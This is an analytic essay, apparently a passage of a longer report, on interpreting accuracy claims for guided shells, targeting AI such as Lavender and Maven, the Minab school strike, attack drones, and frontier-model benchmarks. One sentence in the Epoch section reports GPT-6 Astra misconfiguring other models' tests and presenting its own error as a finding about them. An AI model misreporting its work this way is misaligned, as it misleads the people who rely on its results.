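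Patt proposed letting users change software more quickly. He testified that Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers succeeded about 50% of the time, while units that relied on distant companies struggled to reach 20%. The comparison wasn't controlled, so the units with programmers may have been better in other ways too. Software changes can't fix every weapon, because a shell may need a new antenna or receiver to pick up a weak signal through strong jamming.

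### Buying guided shells after 2023

On 30 August 2023, the Pentagon announced a $276.5 million order for more Excalibur shells, whose hit rate in Ukraine that month was 6%. Hoffman (2023), in *Raytheon Awarded $276M to Supply Army GPS-Guided Artillery Shells*, notes that the manufacturers had updated the shell to resist jamming better. The order may still have been reasonable, because American forces have more ways to attack jammers than Ukraine does and might fight an enemy with fewer jammers than Russia. But the Ukrainian results gave the Army a strong reason to test the updated shell against current Russian jamming.

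The Army still requested $29 million for Excalibur in its 2026 budget. HigherGov's *Precision Artillery Munitions* describes the shell as resistant to GPS jamming and lists work to add receivers for the newer coded military signal. The Army planned to receive the first shells from that budget in April 2027.

Other weapons rely less on satellites. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile can navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Ukrainian officials say jamming affects it less, though Russian air defences have shot some down. Companies also promote AI target recognition as a way to overcome jamming.

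In 2026 the US Army gave General Atomics a contract to continue work on a longer-range guided shell. The shell must have a mode that works without GPS, according to Army Times' *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round*. The company had already hit targets more than 74 miles away at Yuma, where the Army tested Excalibur. The Army hopes to field the new shell by fiscal year 2030, which gives possible opponents about four years to prepare.

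## Accuracy figures for AI that recognises targets

Software that recognises a target in a camera picture can steer a weapon after jamming has cut off its satellite guidance. Other software searches intelligence records and suggests people or places to attack. Makers and armed forces often give the accuracy of either kind as a single percentage. That figure may be the share of test pictures that the software labelled correctly, the share of flagged people who really were fighters, or the share of drones that hit their targets. A system can reach 90% on one of these measures and do very badly on another.

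### How a classifier gets its score

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or phone records, into categories. To build one that finds missile launchers, developers collect thousands of aerial photographs and label each one "launcher" or "no launcher". They set some aside and train the program on the rest. A training algorithm compares the program's answer for each photograph with the label, then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers run the program on the photographs they set aside. Its accuracy is the share of those photographs it labels correctly.

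The program usually gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the developers choose the threshold above which a photograph counts as showing a launcher. With a lower threshold, the program finds more real launchers but also raises more false alarms, so an accuracy figure applies only to the threshold used to measure it.

Testing on the photographs set aside shows whether the program has merely memorised its training examples. It doesn't show how well the program will work elsewhere, because those photographs usually come from the same sensors, places and weather as the rest. If every launcher in the collection stood in bright sun, the program may rely partly on shadows, in which case its accuracy will drop under cloud. A launcher also has a different outline from above than from the side, and enemies use camouflage nets and decoys. A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times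 said autonomous targeting was effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged".

Developers of driverless cars can fix many such gaps by collecting more pictures. But pedestrians are much easier to photograph from every angle than Russian or Chinese air-defence missiles, as Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out. Military developers therefore also train on artificial images made from real ones. These artificial images help only if they resemble what the sensor will detect in use.

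### The Air Force experiment

The Defense One article reports a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in late 2021. The Air Force first gave an experimental program data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. It then gave the program data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second sensor's data.

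In Simpson's account, the 90% was the program's own confidence in its answers on the new data. People sometimes retell this as a program that scored 90% in one test and 25% in the next. Confidence scores are useful if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Only about a quarter of this program's answers were. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had chosen its training data. He was more worried by the false confidence than by the low accuracy, and with good reason, because an operator can recheck a picture when the confidence score is low but has no such warning when it is high.

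The experiment changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so it can't show which change lowered the accuracy. Image recognition has also improved a great deal since 2021, so the 25% figure doesn't indicate how a current system would score. A buyer can still ask how far the test data differed from the training data.

### When 90% accuracy gives mostly false alarms

Even if accuracy holds up in the field, most of the people a system flags may be the wrong ones. Suppose a million people live in an area and 2% of them, or 20,000, are fighters. A system is right 90% of the time about fighters and 90% of the time about everyone else. It flags 18,000 of the fighters. It also flags 10% of the other 980,000 people, which is 98,000. Its predictive value, meaning the share of flagged people who really are fighters, is

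18,000 / (18,000 + 98,000) ≈ 15.5%.

More than five out of six flagged people are not fighters. The result depends heavily on how common fighters are:

| Share of people who are fighters | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 50,000 | 90% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 98,000 | 15.5% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |

Developers often test classifiers on data in which about half the examples are targets. Such a test can be misleading because the same system would do far worse in a town where fighters are rare, as the top row shows. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate in the example.

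To reach a predictive value of 90% while finding 18,000 fighters, the system could wrongly flag only 2,000 people, so it would have to classify 99.8% of non-fighters correctly. A second check can help. If analysts reviewed all 116,000 flagged people and were also right 90% of the time, they would confirm 16,200 fighters and wrongly confirm 9,800 others, which raises the predictive value to 62%. But this assumes that the analysts make different mistakes from the system. If they work from the same faulty records, they may approve its errors.

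### The 90% figure for Lavender

The best-known accuracy figure for a system of this kind comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine. Unnamed intelligence sources told him that the Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The system marked about 37,000 people, according to a summary by Common Dreams.

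The sources said that about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved general use of Lavender's lists, according to the passage reproduced by iSideWith.

The staff sampled people the system had already flagged, so this 90% is a predictive value, and the calculation that turned 90% into 15.5% doesn't apply to it. About 2.2 million people lived in Gaza, and if 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked, the system correctly left unmarked roughly 99.8% of the people who weren't militants. The sample was also large enough, since the margin of error with 300 people would be about 3 percentage points.

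The staff counted an identification as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which isn't the same as being a fighter whom the laws of war allow an army to attack. They may also have relied on the same records as the system. One of Abraham's sources, quoted by Common Dreams, said that most of the mistakes came from suspects passing their phones to someone else. Staff reviewing the files could confirm that a phone's owner belonged to Hamas without noticing that someone else was now carrying it. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

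The 10% error rate also excludes other people a strike might kill. The sources described attacks on suspects in their family homes, so a strike on a correctly identified man could also kill his relatives. The later checks would not have caught many errors. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, according to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no link to Hamas.

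In a reply to the *Guardian*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claim. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It added that the database was not a list of people approved for attack and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The IDF did not mention the 90% figure or the sample in its reply.

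The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, since both could describe a tool that combines records and ranks people by suspicion. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile them. The IDF was also describing its rules, while Abraham's sources were describing what officers did under pressure. But the accounts contradict each other on whether analysts usually made a real check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems, although the evidence suggests that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The researcher Lucy Suchman writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”* that the Pentagon and allied militaries don't publish the details needed to assess such systems either.

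### What a drone's hit rate measures

Makers of AI-guided drones usually quote a hit rate. Many of these drones use AI for terminal guidance, which means steering in the last part of the flight. Someone selects a target on a screen, and the software then tracks it and steers towards it, even if jamming breaks the radio link. A hit shows that the tracking, flight controls and airframe worked, but not that the software would have picked the right target by itself.

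Shield AI, an American company, makes flight software called Hivemind. Its president, Ryan Tseng, says that munitions using it hit their targets at a rate of 75% or higher "in real conflicts", according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. Combat results are better evidence than results from a test range, but a buyer would need to know how many shots Tseng counted. Three hits in four shots would be consistent with a true rate from 19% to 99%, while 75 in 100 would narrow that to between 65% and 83%. The buyer would also need to know whether the 75% includes munitions that failed to launch, who confirmed the hits, and how much jamming there was.

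### Helsing's HX-2 in trials and in combat

Much more is public about the HX-2, a 12-kilogram attack drone from the German company Helsing. It hit its target in all 17 launches in a secret German trial in October 2025, according to press reports summarised by UNITED24 Media. In a statement the following January, Helsing (2026) claimed hit rates of 100% or very close to it in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

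Its early results in Ukraine were much worse. Militarnyi, citing the German newspaper *WELT*, reports that a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry recorded five hits in 14 attempts. The last column below gives the range of true hit rates consistent with each result at the 95% confidence level.

| Trial or deployment of the HX-2 | Hits | Consistent true rate |
|---|---|---|
| German trial, October 2025 | 17 of 17 | 80% to 100% |
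| Front line in Ukraine, 2025 | 5 of 14 | 13% to 65% |
| US Army exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | 15 of 17 | 64% to 99% |

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the first two rows. If the drone hit 80% of the time, the probability of five or fewer hits in 14 attempts would be less than 1 in 2,000.

Accounts of the cause differ. WELT blamed mostly technical faults, including unstable video, trouble acquiring targets and rigid touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blamed Russian jamming for the same hit rate. Both may have contributed, since jamming can make video unstable. A German military presentation noted that the drones tested in Ukraine lacked some promised AI functions, according to UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks*. The five hits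 in 14 are therefore fair evidence about the drones Ukraine received, but weaker evidence about the finished AI.

Bloomberg also reported that only 25% of the HX-2s in one set of front-line tests launched, because of faults in the catapult. If those that launched hit 36% of the time, only about 9% of the drones that crews tried to launch would have hit a target. Helsing rejected the claim of frequent launch failures, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). The company also said that the unit that tested the drone had asked for more than 1,000 more, which suggests that the crews found it at least somewhat useful.

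The later evidence is better, though mixed. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a reporter watched a crew near Pokrovsk struggle to start an HX-2 and then abort the flight in cloudy weather. On its next mission the crew hit a truck. The unit's senior sergeant said an earlier Helsing model, the HF-1, had also begun badly but now hit more than 50% of its targets in the area. Soldiers of another brigade said about 80% of the HX-2s they launched hit their targets, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. That article relies on a video from Ukrainian state-owned media.

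UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* reports the 15 hits in Lithuania, along with two near-misses. That exercise included jamming, as did a three-week European trial in Portugal in autumn 2026. Helsing claimed a "100% strike rate" in Portugal, including strikes on moving targets. These results are encouraging, but Excalibur also passed its American tests against jamming before Russian operators learned to defeat it.

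An industry source told Rozouvan (2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*) that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions by October 2026. A reliable log of 1,000 of them would be enough to estimate the hit rate to within about 3 percentage points. When DW asked Helsing for the current rate in April, the company didn't give one and said that too few drones had flown at the front for a basic assessment.

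None of these figures measures target recognition by itself. The crew commander near Pokrovsk said the HX-2 can find targets on its own, but that a pilot confirms each one and the software can't tell whether a vehicle has already been destroyed. Helsing once told Janes that Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting places such as kindergartens.

### Stark and Anduril

The Virtus drone, made by another German company, Stark, missed both its targets in Kenya in late 2025, and one drone caught fire on impact, according to The Jerusalem Post. Virtus had also failed twice in a German trial days earlier. The German military nevertheless announced that all the manufacturers in its trials had scored direct hits. A manufacturer could score a direct hit and still miss on other attempts, so the announcement was of little use for comparing the drones.

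In November 2026 the Virtus and the HX-2 both passed German live-fire trials, so Stark may well have fixed its drone in the intervening year. The procurement office disclosed neither the number of shots nor the success rates (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). The trials tested whether the drones could hit designated targets and whether their warheads worked, but did not test the search for a target.

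Palmer Luckey, founder of the American company Anduril, said in March 2025 that its Altius drones, which can carry a warhead, had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets", Reuters reported. That total, even if correct, doesn't give a hit rate, because a few lucky hits on expensive radars could be worth as much as many hits on trucks. In November 2025 two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida, one after a nosedive of 8,000 feet, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Two crashes are too few to give a failure rate, and Anduril replied that critics were relying on a "small handful of alleged setbacks", according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

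The same caution applies to the drone's successes. Taiwan's army reported a 100% hit rate when it first fired the Altius at targets at sea (ETtoday, *陸軍天馬操演Altius-600M無人機首度對海打擊 命中率100％*, 2026). The exercise used at least three launchers with four drones each (Lariosa, *Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets*, 2026). Twelve hits from 12 shots would give 95% confidence only that the true hit rate under those conditions was at least 78%.

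### Machines against human operators

A system that makes mistakes may still be better than the people it would replace. The proximity fuze, an early example, timed a shell's explosion far better than gunners with time fuzes could. Image classifiers have matched or beaten people on some standard sets of photographs for about a decade.

In a US Air Force exercise in 2025 called DASH-2, human staff and AI tools both planned how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times as fast per plan. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The speed is still useful if staff can find the bad plans quickly. But if checking each plan took five minutes, checking all ten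 would take 50 minutes, longer than the staff took to write their own three.

Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, argued in July 2026 that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, commanders should "let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). The argument is reasonable if the AI is better, because people also misidentify targets, especially when tired or under fire. Lavender's reported 10% error rate would be an improvement if analysts working alone were wrong 20% of the time, but it would be worse if they were wrong 5% of the time. To find out, an army would have to give the AI and the analysts the same cases and compare their answers with evidence that neither had used.

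## The Maven system in the 2026 Iran war

The Maven Smart System is software that the American company Palantir makes for the US military. It combines intelligence from many sources to help commanders choose targets and plan attacks. American forces relied on it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, and officials praised the campaign's speed and precision. About an hour into the war, at least one American missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children.

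### How Maven turns data into a proposed strike

The system grew out of Project Maven, with which the Pentagon first tried to bring AI into its routine work nearly a decade ago. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists the tasks that Maven's tools now cover. In the order of an attack, they go roughly like this:

1. Maven collects data and shows it on a single screen. It draws on nine main kinds of sensor, including video, radar and intercepted signals, and on older databases, according to the defence analyst Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*.
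2. Recognition software finds objects and people of interest, classifies them and tracks them.
3. Planners combine these finds with sites already on file and rank the candidates.
4. Software matches targets with available weapons, then drafts and compares plans of attack.
5. Another tool estimates the likely harm to civilians and buildings nearby.
6. A person approves or rejects the strike.
7. Afterwards, more tools help with damage assessment.

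Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, reportedly helped with the third step. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) explains that Maven's own algorithms identify potential targets, while Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. Both are decision support systems, which give people information and plans, whereas an automated weapon can select or attack a target by itself. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government, in a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centres, said it had also used Musk's AI model, Grok, to enable strikes on Iran.

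Human approval can mean that an officer spent an hour studying the original images or just clicked through a list. Several Western militaries require only "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, and RUSI says it remains unclear how closely people supervised the AI tools in Iran.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Many accounts attribute the first figure to American forces alone. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, said in March that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed the campaign was very precise, and Arquilla quotes a description of it as the "most precise"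 in history.

Neither total shows how many of the targets were what planners thought they were. Even with a predictive value of 99%, which would be excellent, the list of 13,000 targets would have included 130 wrong ones. Arquilla counts nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals hit in the following weeks. With the Minab school, that makes about 35 places, or 0.3% of the targets. The true error rate could be lower, because some of these buildings may have stood beside a real military target, or higher, because nobody has published a count of wrongly chosen homes or warehouses. But the figure shows that Minab alone can't disprove the claim of record precision. To support the claim, the Pentagon would have to find out what each target really was.

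Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that without such checks a military can't say whether its AI tools "are making things better or worse".

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines American strikes in Somalia, an early use of Maven, and finds that civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI to its targeting there. This doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, since commanders may also have attacked more often or under looser rules. But Shabibi found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

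The speed of the strikes also didn't bring victory. By July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military success.

### The school in Minab

American officials said the strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at 10.45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

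The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. A video that The New York Times (2026) verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base next door the same day, and no other country in the war fires Tomahawks. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. President Trump blamed Iran and suggested that it might have Tomahawks, but no official offered evidence of that. The American government has since said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties.

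The number of dead is less certain. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175, a figure that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) repeated and American senators were still using in July. Other reports in March gave at least 165 or 168. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers. Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, and Airwars lists at least 157 dead, with 95 wounded. The last three counts are probably the most reliable because they are the most detailed and nearly agree.

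### Did each target get less than three minutes?

Arquilla blames the pace. American and Israeli forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, and a day has 1,440 minutes, so each target got

1,440 / 500 ≈ 2.9 minutes

of human attention. On the first day, with 1,000 targets, the same method gives 1.4 minutes.

The calculation assumes that one person or team reviews every target in turn, and starts only on the day of the strike. If several teams work at once, each can take longer:

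| Teams working around the clock | Minutes per target at 500 a day | Minutes per target at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 29 | 14 |
| 50 | 144 | 72 |

Planners can also review fixed sites such as bases and factories weeks before a war. The school was probably on a list prepared this way, since the missile struck within an hour of the first attacks. Arquilla's figure is therefore the rate at which the whole system processed targets, and people could have spent much longer on a particular target.

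Other evidence does suggest that targeting was rushed. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The officials said that work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours, and that the demand for an overwhelming first day left less time for extra confirmation.

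Arquilla's single queue was close to the truth for one important check, because Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. If a basic search of recent satellite pictures and public maps takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours. That is about two working days for ten people and 21 for one person. No one on the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

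### Which part failed

The missile seems to have hit where it was aimed. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a person familiar with the strike who said the building was on an approved target list. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that a United Nations fact-finding mission also concluded that the Americans had aimed at the school building itself and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base. As with the Baghdad bunker in 1991, accurate guidance made a badly chosen target more deadly.

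The Defense Intelligence Agency's target database was years out of date. It still showed the school as part of the base, and Central Command used it to prepare the strike, according to Newswav's summary of reporting by The New York Times. The building had once been inside the compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that satellite images show it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that by 2018 the site had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

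One American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw them.

But an old record may not fully explain the strike. The person quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer said the military had identified the building as a factory. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the UN mission's finding that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it sufficiently. If so, planners made a second mistake with more recent information. Updating the database to show a primary school would have helped only if someone had then used that record to question the intelligence about the commander.

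The software is harder to judge. Someone entered the school's site labelled as an IRGC facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The public evidence doesn't suggest that Maven misread a picture of the school. Perfect object recognition wouldn't have prevented the error, because the label came from the database.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said the government was mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. So the military had gone to war without at least some automatic checks that were possible at the time.

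Whether that is a fault in the software depends on what the Pentagon ordered. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". The Navy had a similar problem with the Sparrow missile, whose makers delivered roughly the quality their contracts required. Palantir now advertises civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). A buyer should ask how many outdated records the new features find in a test set with known errors.

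The human check failed, but accounts differ on how. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings, built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, to verify old intelligence again (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Two of them said that senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists (Consortium News, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why they thought it would.

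Both accounts could be true of different people, or the warnings could have appeared in a separate program from Maven. The two problems need different solutions. Better software would help staff who wrongly assume that a record has been checked, but it would do little about commanders who see a warning and carry on, unless it also blocked approval of the target until someone had looked at a recent picture.

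In either case, a reviewer who relied on the same record as the software couldn't catch the software's error, just as the Mark 14's depth recorder couldn't reveal the torpedo's. The US Air Force had already warned in a 2025 doctrine note on AI, which Arquilla quotes, that inaccurate data can lead to "erroneous decisions".

### Did the headlines blame the wrong thing?

RUSI argues that much of the coverage misunderstood what the AI did. People use Maven's tools for separate tasks, with different amounts of automation, and the system doesn't turn raw data into an approved target by itself. In RUSI's view, the Minab strike appears to have been a human error, caused by carelessness with old intelligence and probably made worse by cuts to the civilian-harm teams. Blaming a machine could let the responsible commanders and analysts avoid accountability.

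The evidence about the database supports RUSI's view, and so does an earlier case. In 1988, long before such software existed, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. American officials told The New York Times in March that the Minab strike, too, probably resulted from a common human error in war.

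But RUSI separates human and machine error too sharply. If staff trusted Maven to catch old records, the software affected how carefully they checked, even if it worked as designed. RUSI itself says that AI tools were almost certainly involved in preparing the strike, and warns that their speed can start to drive human decisions. Lewis similarly says that, in his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can make the same error faster if it copies existing procedures.

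A longer target list also raises the chance of hitting a school or hospital by mistake. Suppose that one record in 500 wrongly describes a school or hospital as a military site, and that reviewers catch 80% of these errors. A campaign against 100 targets would then have about a 4% chance of hitting at least one school or hospital by mistake. With 1,000 targets the chance is about 33%, and with 13,000 it is more than 99%. To attack ten times as many targets without making more of these mistakes, a military would have to cut the share of errors that reviewers miss to about a tenth, in this example from 20% to 2%.

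### Nine months without published findings

The UN mission said in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk to civilians. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to the US government three times and got no reply, so it had to judge what American officials knew without hearing from them.

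The Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school, an American official told the Associated Press (2026). In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked what part Maven had played. Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In July, a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) demanded the complete, unredacted investigation.

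The Pentagon says it can't comment while the investigation continues. It may have good reason to keep parts of the report secret, since a description of how Maven ranks targets could help an enemy design decoys. But newspapers have already described the outdated record, and Iran would gain little military advantage from learning its date or whether a warning appeared on someone's screen. Maven's logs, if the military kept them, might record both, along with anything Claude contributed. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

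## Claims about frontier AI models

Claude, which reportedly helped planners rank targets in Iran, is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies make many claims about such models, from scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI models) to new mathematical discoveries. Anyone with a computer can check some of these claims, but others depend on records that only the company or the military can see.

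| Kind of claim | Who can check it | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in computer-checkable form | Anyone, with free software | How the model found it, and with how much help |
| Score on a public benchmark | Anyone with access to the model | Whether the model trained on similar questions |
| A company's measurements of its own work | The company and outsiders it invites | How the company chose and scored the tasks |
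| Abilities of a model with restricted release | Selected customers and evaluators | Evidence the developer keeps private |
| Usefulness in classified military work | Officials with clearance and a need-to-know | Nearly everything |

### Proofs that anyone can check

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Readers can accept this result without trusting OpenAI, because the proof is in a form that a computer can check.

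In such a proof, the author writes the theorem and every step in a precise formal language. A checking program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. The program applies the same rules whether a mathematician or an AI model wrote the proof. People still have to read the theorem to make sure the formal version matches the original problem, but the theorem is far shorter than the proof.

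A checked proof covers every case in the theorem, whereas a successful missile shot is evidence about only one missile on one day. A sceptic can also repeat the proof check with very little effort.

Ordinary written proofs offer less protection. On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A checking program would have rejected any step that relied on the wrong sign. Still, OpenAI corrected these mistakes quickly, while the Mark 14's depth error lasted for years.

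Checking a proof can confirm that it is valid, but not the seller's account of how it was produced. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. The proof would be just as valid if they had taken a year or had a great deal of human help. It also can't show how many other problems the agents tried and failed to solve, which a buyer would need to know to estimate their reliability.

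### Benchmarks and real work

Few military or office tasks have an automatic checker, so buyers often rely on benchmarks. A benchmark score can be accurate and still mislead buyers about how useful a model is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons: benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, their designers often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than from people, and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

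Three employees of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six leading models some of Epoch's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They graded the results by the standards they use for employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes on every task.

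A score of 65% sounds like a narrow failure, but a finished piece of work has to meet all its requirements, just as every part of a missile has to function. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, it will meet all 20 in only about

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of attempts. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't, but it shows why a high average can go with few acceptable results.

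The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on newer models. The two in the title lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, but neither met the employee standard. They can still be useful, since a person can correct a draft in less time than it takes to write one, but a buyer who plans to remove the person needs work that is acceptable without correction.

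Software development shows a similar gap on a larger scale. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan (September 2026) reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Both figures can be right. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while testing, review and decisions take as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

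1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.3.

A seller who quotes the 180% figure is describing the part that improved most, but the 30% figure matters more to a commander waiting for working software.

### What the companies measure about themselves

OpenAI has published two reports on how much AI agents help its researchers. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. In its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), the company estimated that agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

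Coding agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An overall success rate can therefore rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 60%, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 57%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so its figures don't isolate improvements in the models.

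The scoring also leaves room for error. In OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 100 tasks produced 40 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 30 uncertain results, this method would give a success rate of 57%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The Army's scores for the Patriot had a similar weakness, but the Army counted many doubtful cases as successes instead of leaving them out.

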